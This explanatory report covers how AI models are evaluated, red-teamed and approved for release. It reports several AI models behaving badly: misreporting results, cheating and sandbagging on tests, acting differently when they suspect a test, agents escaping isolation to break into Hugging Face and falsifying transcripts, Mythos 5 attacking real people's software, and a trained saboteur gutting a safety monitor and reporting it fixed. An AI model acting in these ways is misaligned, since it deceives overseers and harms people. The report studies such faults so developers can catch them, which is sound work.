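People can also be wrong to overrule an AI judge. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes running Claude Fable 5.2 on a benchmark of tasks that tempt a model to cheat. The AI graders flagged some of its attempts. After skimming them, peralice at first thought the graders were wrong, because the model's account of its work seemed honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in its code differed from the ones it had reported. Anyone checking a verdict therefore has to look at the work itself as well as the model's description of it.

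GPT-5.3-Codex helped to design a measure of its own performance. An OpenAI researcher wanted to know how much more the model accomplished in each turn of a conversation. The model wrote several simple programs that searched for patterns in text to estimate how often users reacted well or badly and how often it asked for clarification. It then ran the programs on all the session logs and wrote a report. OpenAI concluded that users were happier because the model understood them better, made more progress and asked fewer questions.

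But a model also asks fewer questions if it guesses what the user wants, and pattern-matching programs cannot easily detect this guessing. Here the model chose the measure, applied it to its own work and reported the result. A developer could have people read a random sample of sessions and compare their impressions with the programs' counts.

Summaries are even harder to check than individual scores because a reader cannot tell what they omit. In another analysis, Codex summarized thousands of data points from early testing in under three minutes. Requiring a fixed format helps if it lists every planned test, every excluded run and the reason for each exclusion.

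### How the choice of cases makes a headline

An average can mislead even when the judge is accurate, if the test cases are unrepresentative. In Anthropic's test of research judgment, Claude Mythos Preview's next step beat the researcher's 64% of the time. But the researcher had taken a detour in all 129 moments tested, so the figure doesn't show how often the model would do better at a typical moment.

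As a check on the judge, Anthropic repeated the test with 127 moments where the researcher's next move had already been strong. In those, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. That figure covers the models as a group, so it may not be exactly right for Mythos Preview. If it is close, the result for a mixture of moments depends heavily on the proportions:

| Share of moments where the researcher had taken a detour | How often the model's step wins |
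|---|---|
| 100% | 64% |
| 75% | 53% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 25% | 31% |
| 0% | 20% |

If detours made up half of the moments, the model would beat the researchers 42% of the time. It would beat them overall only if detours made up more than about 68% of the moments. Nobody has published the real proportion, so the test cannot show whether the model has better judgment than the people it works with.

The way the moments are selected strongly affects the result. Suppose a model and a researcher have equally good judgment, and each independently picks a good step half the time. In moments where the researcher picked badly, the model picks well half the time and wins. In the other half, both pick badly, and if the judge splits these ties evenly, the model wins 75% of the comparisons in total. In moments where the researcher picked well, it wins only 25%. The actual figures of 64% and 20% are both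 somewhat lower, so they give no reason to think the model was ahead.

The judge also had access to the outcome of each session. The outcome showed that the researcher's detour had wasted time, but not whether the model's suggestion would have worked, because nobody had tried it.

The rise from 51% to 64% between Anthropic's models is more informative, but with so few moments, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points. The improvement is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

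### Models that recognize a test

A test score predicts how a model will behave in real use only if the model behaves the same way during the test. Many models, including American and Chinese ones, can now recognize that they are probably being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found it in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

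One way to measure whether a model knows it is being tested is to ask it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to come from a test. Given one of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the test the higher likelihood 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

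Researchers can also count how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning. This is easy, but it misses awareness that the model doesn't put into words. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of evaluation awareness that the model did not always verbalize.

Anthropic looks for unspoken evaluation awareness by examining the model's internal activity. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026), an investigator reviews each transcript with tools that read this activity, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the awareness to a particular choice the model made. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic did not report whether the awareness made behavior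 better or worse, or by how much.

To check whether a model behaves differently because it recognizes a test, researchers can suppress the internal activity that represents being in a test, then run the test again. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.7, deceptive behavior rose more than it had in earlier models. Suppression could also disrupt other parts of the model's thinking, so researchers need to suppress unrelated activity too and compare the results.

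### What a good score means at 96%

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) also reports this figure. The 96% may include episodes where the model was not convinced it was being evaluated, and it does not measure how often the thought changed what the model did. It therefore cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's 43%, which counts only cases where awareness influenced a choice.

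Still, the finding greatly reduces what we can learn from a good score. Suppose a test has 1,000 episodes and the model behaves well in all of them. If every episode is representative of real use, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad behavior is below about 0.3%. But if we want to know how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test, we can count only the 40 episodes in which it did not mention one, and the limit rises to about 7%. Even that limit may be too low, because the model could have been aware of the test in some of those 40 without mentioning it.

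Running more episodes of the same test does not solve the problem, because the model would probably suspect that most of those were tests too. A good score mainly shows that the model can behave well when it thinks someone may be checking.

Models differ in how much their behavior changes when they suspect they are being tested. When peralice added one line to a task that tempted models to cheat, saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1 cheated 57% of the time without the line and 53% with it. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls the results tentative. But the two closely related models differed greatly, and any developer can repeat the test.

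Knowing that it is being tested can also make a model's score worse. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI (*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, 2026). The tests covered long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong idea of what the test measured.

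Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them only that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it. For example, a model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence may ignore a warning that it would respect in ordinary work.

This may explain why peralice's one line had such a strong effect on Fable 5.2. The line said there was a test and implied that the test was about behavior. Developers who check for awareness should therefore record what the model thinks the test is for, and compare its test results with its behavior in real use wherever they can.

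Without that comparison, people can disagree about what an improvement means. In July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked real people's software during an AISI evaluation, and AISI and Anthropic then both found it the most aggressive model they had tested. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organizations disagree about whether this was because the models were better trained or because they recognized the test.

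Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model believed it was in a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they recreated the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

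### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognizes a test could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, where a low score may lead developers to skip extra safeguards or retraining.

The basic way to measure deliberate underperformance is to give a model the same problems with and without a reason to fail. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research gave models multiplication problems and a document about the consequences of their scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99% of the problems correctly when the document gave it a reason to do well, and 34% when the document said that a score above 50% would lead the developers to remove its arithmetic skills. This method works only if the tester can guess what would motivate the model.

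Sometimes a model's score reveals that it is underperforming on purpose. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing produces about 25 correct answers, with a standard deviation of about 4. A model that gets only 10 right almost certainly recognized many of the correct answers and avoided them. To escape detection, a more careful model would copy the score and typical mistakes of a weaker one.

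In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues tested whether auditors can detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Further training was the best way to recover the hidden ability, and sometimes a single correct demonstration was enough. But it also improved some models that had not been sandbagging, so a higher score after training does not prove that a model was. A developer deciding on safeguards may not need that proof, because the higher score is the safer estimate of what the model can do.

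### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI was running AI agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, when hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to influence the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from the agents' messages and reasoning.

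Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", data that would prove it had succeeded. The benchmark's developers did not realize that some of the tasks were impossible. Agents with those tasks often looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered other agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from them. About 1,200 agents eventually shared more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

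Within hours, the agents had figured out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They kept going because they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way. METR found that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the transcript check the agents were trying to defeat.

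Several ordinary testing faults contributed to this. Some tasks had no solution, the isolation was incomplete, and the agents had a strong incentive to find out how the scoring worked. If people had attempted a sample of the tasks beforehand, they might have found that some were impossible. Developers can also make cheating less attractive by letting agents report a broken task without losing points.

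The incident also cast doubt on transcripts as evidence. The agents researched ways to change the record of their own actions, and METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small successful falsifications. A test system should therefore record actions from outside the environment the agent controls. METR had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to examine, and its investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable".

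## Searching for failures before release

Developers use red-teaming to find failures that fixed tests miss, ideally before the model reaches users or starts work on its successor. At first, people did most of the searching. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic released a collection of 38,961 attacks on its models. The harmful replies ranged from offensive language to subtler unethical advice. Among models trained with human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack, but this was not true of the other kinds tested. A search on this scale is expensive and has to be repeated for each new model.

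### The search loop

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A classifier then picked out tens of thousands of offensive answers. In some versions, the question writer learned by reinforcement learning, so it wrote more of the kinds of questions that had already drawn offensive answers.

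Newer systems build whole situations, as Bloom does, but the loop is similar:

1. A person or model writes a starting instruction, such as "find out whether the model hides its mistakes from the user."
2. An auditor model turns the instruction into a situation, and plays the user and any tools.
3. The target, which is the model under test, responds.
4. The auditor reads the response and decides what to try next. It may continue the conversation or go back to an earlier point and take a different route.
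5. An AI judge scores the transcript. People read the highest-scoring ones, and the developer can use them to write new starting instructions.

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, works this way. At launch, *Petri* reported tests of 14 leading models using 111 starting instructions. The tool drew out deception, cooperation with harmful requests and attempts to undermine oversight. Anthropic has since used it on every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 onward. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the situations harder to recognize as tests. In May 2026, Anthropic handed the tool to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026).

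Anthropic uses Petri for alignment audits, which look for hidden goals and unwanted habits as well as harmful replies.

### Many hits, few faults

A search that builds on attacks that worked can use most of its attempts to find the same fault again. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes an experiment in which two automated tools attacked the same small model on 560 practice tasks, using prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that an AI agent will read). PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

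The researchers then trained two copies of the model, each to resist one collection, and tried three unfamiliar attacks on both. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy failed in 11. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups.

The researchers think the tools kept reusing a few tricks. Both tools had checks to encourage variety, but the checks measured differences in wording, so a tool can pass them by adding irrelevant text. The researchers' own system sorts successful attacks by technique and gives extra reward for a new technique. Readers of a red-teaming report therefore need to know how many distinct faults the search found and when it last found a new one.

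Some reported failures are not real. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a tool that reported many successful attacks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful request. The tool's scorer counted them as successes because it only checked for certain phrases. According to the paper, scorers of this kind catch about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless replies.

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 attempts to make a model fail, and 10 succeed. The scorer catches 9 of those and wrongly flags 297 of the other 990, so about 3% of its 306 reports are real. Catching all 10 would barely improve that percentage. Cutting the false alarm rate from 30% to 1% would leave about 19 reports, roughly half of them real.

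### Planting a fault to test the search

If a search finds nothing, the model may be sound or the search may be poor. To tell these apart, researchers plant a fault in a model and see whether searchers who don't know what it is can find it.

Anthropic ran a game of this kind in March 2025. One team secretly trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four other teams investigated the model by talking to it and examining its training data and internal activity. Three of the four found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026).

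People can play such a game only once, because afterward they know the answer. AI agents can start afresh each time. In July 2025, Anthropic described three of them in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*:

- **An investigator** played the same game as the human teams. It found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, often because it fixed on an early idea and did not let go. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.
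- **An evaluation builder** wrote a test for a behavior that a researcher had named. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished a model with the behavior from one without it.
- **A red-teaming agent** held hundreds of conversations at once and found 7 of 10 planted behaviors. It also produced many other transcripts that looked suspicious, and a person had to review them.

Pooling helped the investigators less than it could have. If ten agents each have an independent 13% chance of success, at least one will succeed 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰), compared with 43% for four agents. If Anthropic's pool contained ten or more, either the agents shared blind spots or the combining agent sometimes overlooked the right answer. Anthropic had also developed the investigator on this game, so even 42% may be optimistic.

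For AuditBench, a broader test, Sheshadri and colleagues prepared 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

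The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied prompts for the target. Other tools lowered the agent's success rate. One altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest, but the target then reported faults it didn't have. The agent pursued these false reports and succeeded only 22.3% of the time.

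How a model learned its fault affected the agent's success about as much as the choice of tool did. Across all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned the fault from documents describing it. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned the fault from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which group a fault that arose by accident would resemble.

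Some planted faults may also be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested whether 13 of the AuditBench models showed their planted behavior. To pass, a model had to show the behavior in more than half of its replies to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed. The paper's detection method worked on all seven, but a search of the other six might find nothing because the planted behavior is so weak.

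### Telling sound models from faulty ones

Every AuditBench model has a planted fault, and a run can count as successful even if it includes nine wrong guesses. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often an agent would report a fault in a model that has none.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and prepared two benign versions. They then used Petri to audit all five with the settings that Anthropic uses before a release, which produce about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model removed the patterns the monitor searched for and reported that the service was fixed.

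A researcher with two hours to review the results identified all five models correctly. The automated summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, the AI judge had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts, but the evidence was lost when the system combined them with all the others. If 10 transcripts out of 2,000 score 10 and the rest average 2, the average is only 2.04. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including those the judge had rated as bizarre.

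False alarms were a real possibility. The benign versions behaved worse than the Claude models that Anthropic releases, and one of them gave a misleading report while acting as a monitor. The researcher put each benign version's chance of being a saboteur below 50%, but not near zero. Average scores could not separate the two subtler saboteurs from the benign versions, so any cut-off low enough to catch those saboteurs would probably have flagged a benign version too.

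The saboteurs had not learned to hide their sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues expect sabotage that looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to detect, because an auditor might have to compare average performance over many tasks.

### What the auditor knows

An auditor who knows what to look for is more likely to find it, but also more likely to see it where it doesn't exist. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained Qwen models of three sizes to encourage a user to act on the user's extreme views when doing so would help one particular politician, and to behave normally otherwise. The models showed this loyalty in about 70% of the conversations that met the condition.

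Lamerton and Roger then gave auditors five levels of information. Five standard ways of questioning the models found nothing at the first three levels, even when the auditor knew which kind of conversation would activate the loyalty. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, these methods succeeded 0% to 17% of the time, depending on the method and model.

When the auditor knew both the name and the condition, Petri drew out loyal-looking behavior in 40–50% of its audits of the three trained models. But it also did so in 14 of 20 audits (70%) of the smallest model before loyalty training. At that size, the behavior was therefore no reason to suspect the trained model more than the untrained one.

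An auditor can help check a result by running the same audit on a model without the suspected fault, or by changing the suspected beneficiary. When Lamerton and Roger put other politicians' names into the standard questions for the medium-sized model, the success rate was 4–8%, against 18% with the right name. Access to the training data helped more than talking to the model. An AI monitor could pick out the harmful examples even when they made up about 3% of the data, although it made more mistakes as the share fell.

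Auditors can also look inside the model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that compares a suspect model's internal activity with that of a clean model, without making the suspect model write anything harmful. According to the paper, finding no fault this way does not prove that a model is sound. When testing a successor, auditors must also choose the clean model carefully, because a comparison with an earlier model may not reveal a fault that the successor inherited from it.

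### Which model searches

In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) measured how much a Petri audit depends on the auditor. They looked for reward hacking in coding tasks, using two auditors and two targets. In some audits, the auditor could also consult a real codebase or transcripts of the target's behavior on a related benchmark. The table shows the average score from a panel of three AI judges, on a scale from 1 (no reward hacking) to 10.

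| Auditor | Target | No extra material | With codebase | With transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

The same target can look almost sound or badly flawed, depending on the audit. With no extra material, Grok 4.5 as auditor produced scores more than twice as high as GPT-5.6 Sol's on both targets. The transcripts raised every score, but a short summary of the related benchmark alone had most of the same effect. The auditor had apparently learned what kind of situation to build, but little about the particular target. The increase also disappeared when the researchers described reward hacking differently.

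A fair comparison between a model and its successor needs the same auditor, materials and scenarios. A developer who wants to find as many faults as possible should vary them.

Some models are poor at searching for failures because their safeguards stop them. In tests of whether the target would follow harmful instructions, the provider's filters blocked GPT-5.6 Sol unless it had the codebase. The researchers replaced Claude Sonnet 5 as a judge because it refused so often. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) recommends recording refusals separately from service errors. An early draft of the study had confused the two. Without separate records, readers can mistakenly conclude that a search found no failures when it had barely run.

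The same study describes a trade-off between reliability and coverage. A model that succeeds the same way every time is useful for confirming that a known fault still exists, but a developer needs a model that tries different things to find new faults.

### People and AI as searchers

AI has a clear advantage in searching broadly for failures. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) finds that automated attempts succeeded more often than manual ones on most challenges, especially those that required systematic exploration. People sometimes did better on challenges that required creative reasoning.

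Automation also saves time and money, though less if people still have to read hundreds of suspicious transcripts. Suh (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, adds that it can spare people from reading distressing material, but warns that relying on it too heavily can weaken the human expertise that red-teaming needs.

*Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 15 red-teamers, 11 of whom had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available. The tools have improved since then, but companies still pay people to search for failures. In October 2026, the security company Gray Swan offered $300,000 in prizes for ways to break leading models (Kahn, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, 2026).

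Both AI auditors and human red-teamers have trouble making their tests realistic. An AI auditor has to invent the user, the files and the tools, and the target model may detect that they are artificial. People know more about real users, but the interviewed red-teamers rarely drew on research about them. In Slater and colleagues' experiment, AI judges rated Grok 4.5's scenarios as more realistic with the codebase, and reward hacking fell in the same audits. The target may behave better in realistic work, in which case the simpler audits overstated its reward hacking. Alternatively, the codebase may have kept the auditor from building the situations most likely to elicit reward hacking, so that the realistic audits understated the problem.

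AI searchers can find new kinds of failure, not just new examples of known ones. Anthropic's red-teaming agent found a "spiritual bliss" state in Claude 4, in which conversations drifted toward spiritual themes, although nobody had told it to look for this. But an agent can see the evidence and fail to recognize the fault. In AuditBench, Petri's summaries described one model growing more enthusiastic over a conversation. This was the planted behavior, but the investigator agent mistook it for sycophancy.

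### When to stop

Before starting, a developer should decide how rare a fault the search needs to rule out. If a fault shows up in 1% of prompts, the chance that 299 independent prompts all miss it is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses this figure to argue that ordinary benchmarks are large enough for common faults. For a fault that shows up in 1 in 10,000 prompts, keeping the chance of missing it that low requires about 30,000 prompts, and for 1 in a million, about 3 million. The prompts must also be close to independent, so a thousand rewordings of one attack count for little more than one attempt.

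A skilled search can be more informative than a larger one. Kaur gives the example of a search that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the unsafe model misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts and the safe one half as often, it would take a clean result on about 4,400 ordinary prompts to lower the odds as much. But a high success rate against unsafe models is not enough to make a search informative. If the search also succeeds against 90% of safe models, its failure does not change the odds.

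Developers can also track how often the search finds new kinds of faults. It is too early to stop while new kinds are still appearing. Once they stop, the search may just be repeating a few methods, so it is worth trying a different searcher before concluding that few faults remain.

### Estimating what the search missed

A developer with two searchers can estimate how many faults both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, then check how many in the next catch have marks. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, date the method's use for software faults to 1992.

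Suppose one searcher finds 40 faults and another finds 30, with 20 in common. The second searcher found 20 of the first one's 40, so it seems to find about half of all the faults. If its 30 are half of the total, there are about 60:

*40 × 30 / 20 = 60*

Together the searchers have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different faults, so about 10 remain unseen. This estimate is rough even under ideal conditions, and with these numbers the true total could easily be anywhere from 50 to 70.

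The formula assumes that the second searcher is no more likely to find a fault because the first one did. If the searchers are related models, with similar training and similar ideas about where to look, they will tend to find the same faults. Suppose they share 27 instead of 20, and the model still has 60 faults:

| | Independent searchers | Related searchers |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the first | 40 | 40 |
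| Found by the second | 30 | 30 |
| Found by both | 20 | 27 |
| Different faults found | 50 | 43 |
| Estimated total | 60 | 44 |
| Estimated unseen | 10 | 1 |
| Actually unseen | 10 | 17 |

The related searchers found fewer faults, but their search looks nearly complete.

Unrelated searchers can produce the same error if some faults are much easier to find than others. Suppose each searcher finds 90% of the 30 easiest faults but only 10% of the other 30. Each then finds 30 faults on average, with about 25 in common, nearly all of them easy. The formula estimates a total of about 37 faults instead of 60, and about 25 remain unseen.

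Experience with software supports this concern. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, explain that inspections do not fully meet the assumptions of capture-recapture, so the method underestimates the number of remaining faults. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

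The estimate can also be too high. In AuditBench, the agent identified one model's tendency to defer to users in 17 of 64 runs with conversation alone and 41 of 64 with Petri's transcripts. It identified another model's tendency to withhold information to protect animals in 60 runs with conversation alone and 37 with the transcripts. Searchers with such different strengths find fewer of the same faults than chance would predict, which inflates the estimate. Counting one fault as two because the searchers described it differently also inflates it.

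A developer can check the estimate by planting faults, say ten, before the two related searchers begin. If the formula is right, the pair finds about 97% of all faults, so they should find nearly all ten planted ones. If they find only seven, a better estimate of the real total is 43/0.7, or about 61. This correction is rough with only ten planted faults, and it works only if they are about as hard to find as the real ones.

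## Deciding whether a model may be used or released

After testing and red-teaming, a small group of people decides what the company may do with the model. They can release it to the public, use it only inside the company, send it back for more work, or stop developing it. Several AI companies have written down in advance how they will make this decision if a model might help cause a catastrophe.

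### From a threshold to a signature

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on December 2. The procedure has four parts:

1. **Thresholds.** Anthropic names four developments that call for stronger safeguards. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned models in positions where they could do serious damage, and one concerns AI that automates research.
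2. **Evidence.** Staff collect test results, outside evaluations and information about the safeguards already in place.
3. **Risk report.** Internal experts draft a report on how much risk remains after the safeguards, and whether the benefits justify it. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months, with some passages redacted.
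4. **Sign-off.** The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide what happens to the models. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must also approve it. At least 200 employees receive the full report, so people who don't sign it can notice gaps.

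Most releases do not get a new risk report. Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. For other releases, the reasoning may be several months old, and an examiner should check whether it still fits the new model.

Crossing a threshold does not automatically stop a release. Until February 2026, Anthropic committed to reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. It now lists the strictest measures as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that if one careful company paused alone, less careful ones could set the pace of development. It still promises to delay in some cases, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

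OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to match new laws in California and the European Union, but kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation.

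### Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

Google DeepMind has a similar document, the Frontier Safety Framework. The table paraphrases the thresholds for AI research in Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework.

| Company | Threshold | When a model or company reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Full substitution | Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost |
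| Anthropic | Dramatic acceleration | It observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research |
| OpenAI | High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI | Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
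| Google DeepMind | Acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Google DeepMind | Automation | The model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same total cost |

A company that doubled its pace of progress would meet part of Anthropic's definition but remain far from the fivefold speedup in OpenAI's Critical level. Google DeepMind uses the word "substantially" and gives no number. A statement that a company "has not crossed its threshold" therefore means little without that company's definition.

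Under Anthropic's definition, doubling the rate of progress means making as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise make in two. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and methods become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years would give an 81-fold gain, so a doubled rate means an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold one. Anthropic compares the new rate with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

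In July, Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as met if AI only kept progress at its old rate, even if progress would have slowed to half that rate without AI. AI would have doubled the pace in that case, but Anthropic reasons that the trend might just be continuing, with AI making up for a slowdown elsewhere. The company wants to detect the start of rapid recursive self-improvement, which it acknowledges "has proven difficult to operationalize."

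*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes OpenAI's framework for giving no test for when a research scientist becomes "superhuman". It adds that self-improvement was the only category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an outside evaluator, while outside groups had examined biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging. Adding an outside evaluator would be easier than devising a test for "superhuman", but the evaluator would need OpenAI's internal data to judge how fast its research is moving.

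### How test effort moves the line

Suppose a company sets its threshold at 50 points on a test of research ability, and a model scores 46. The standard error, which measures how much the score would vary with a new set of similar questions, is 4, so the score is one standard error below the threshold. If the errors follow a bell curve and the company knows nothing else about the model, there is about a 16% chance that the model's true score is at least 50.

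Someone then improves the harness and gives the model more time, and the score rises by 6 points to 52. The score is now above the threshold, although nobody has changed the model's parameters.

| Test | Score | Standard error | Chance that the true value is at least 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary effort | 46 | 4 | 16% |
| Ordinary effort, four times as many questions | 46 | 2 | 2% |
| Better effort to draw out the ability | 52 | 4 | 69% |

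The middle row is the most misleading. Using four times as many questions halves the standard error, so the company becomes much more confident that the model is below the line. But the standard error covers only the choice of questions, not the ability that a weak harness failed to draw out. The larger test is more precise but still underestimates what the model can do.

The decision also depends on the safety margin. If the rule is only that the score must be below 50, the model passes with the first test's score of 46. If the company must be 95% confident that the true value is below 50, a score with a standard error of 4 has to be 43.4 or lower, so the model fails. Whoever chooses the margin and how much effort goes into testing therefore has a large influence on the decision, even if someone else signs it. The company should fix both before it sees a score.

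After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Fortune (2026) reported a dispute over whether a model had crossed the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI was treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked. Fortune also reported a more cautious view, that the threshold might require a more severe vulnerability, such as one that gives deep control of an operating system.

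OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in its next frontier model. Acting on that conclusion means treating the model as if it has those capabilities until evidence rules them out. In the example above, a company that acts whenever it cannot rule out a crossing with 95% confidence would add safeguards at a score of 46, while a company that waits for proof of a crossing would not add them even at 52.

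### Using a model inside the company

A public release exposes a model to strangers who may misuse it, while internal use gives the model access to the company's code, tests and training runs. Anthropic expects the risk of sabotage by misaligned AI to appear first in models that AI companies use heavily themselves, because those models could influence their successors' training and the evidence about their successors' safety. Companies therefore need to decide separately whether to use a model internally, before it starts work on its successor.

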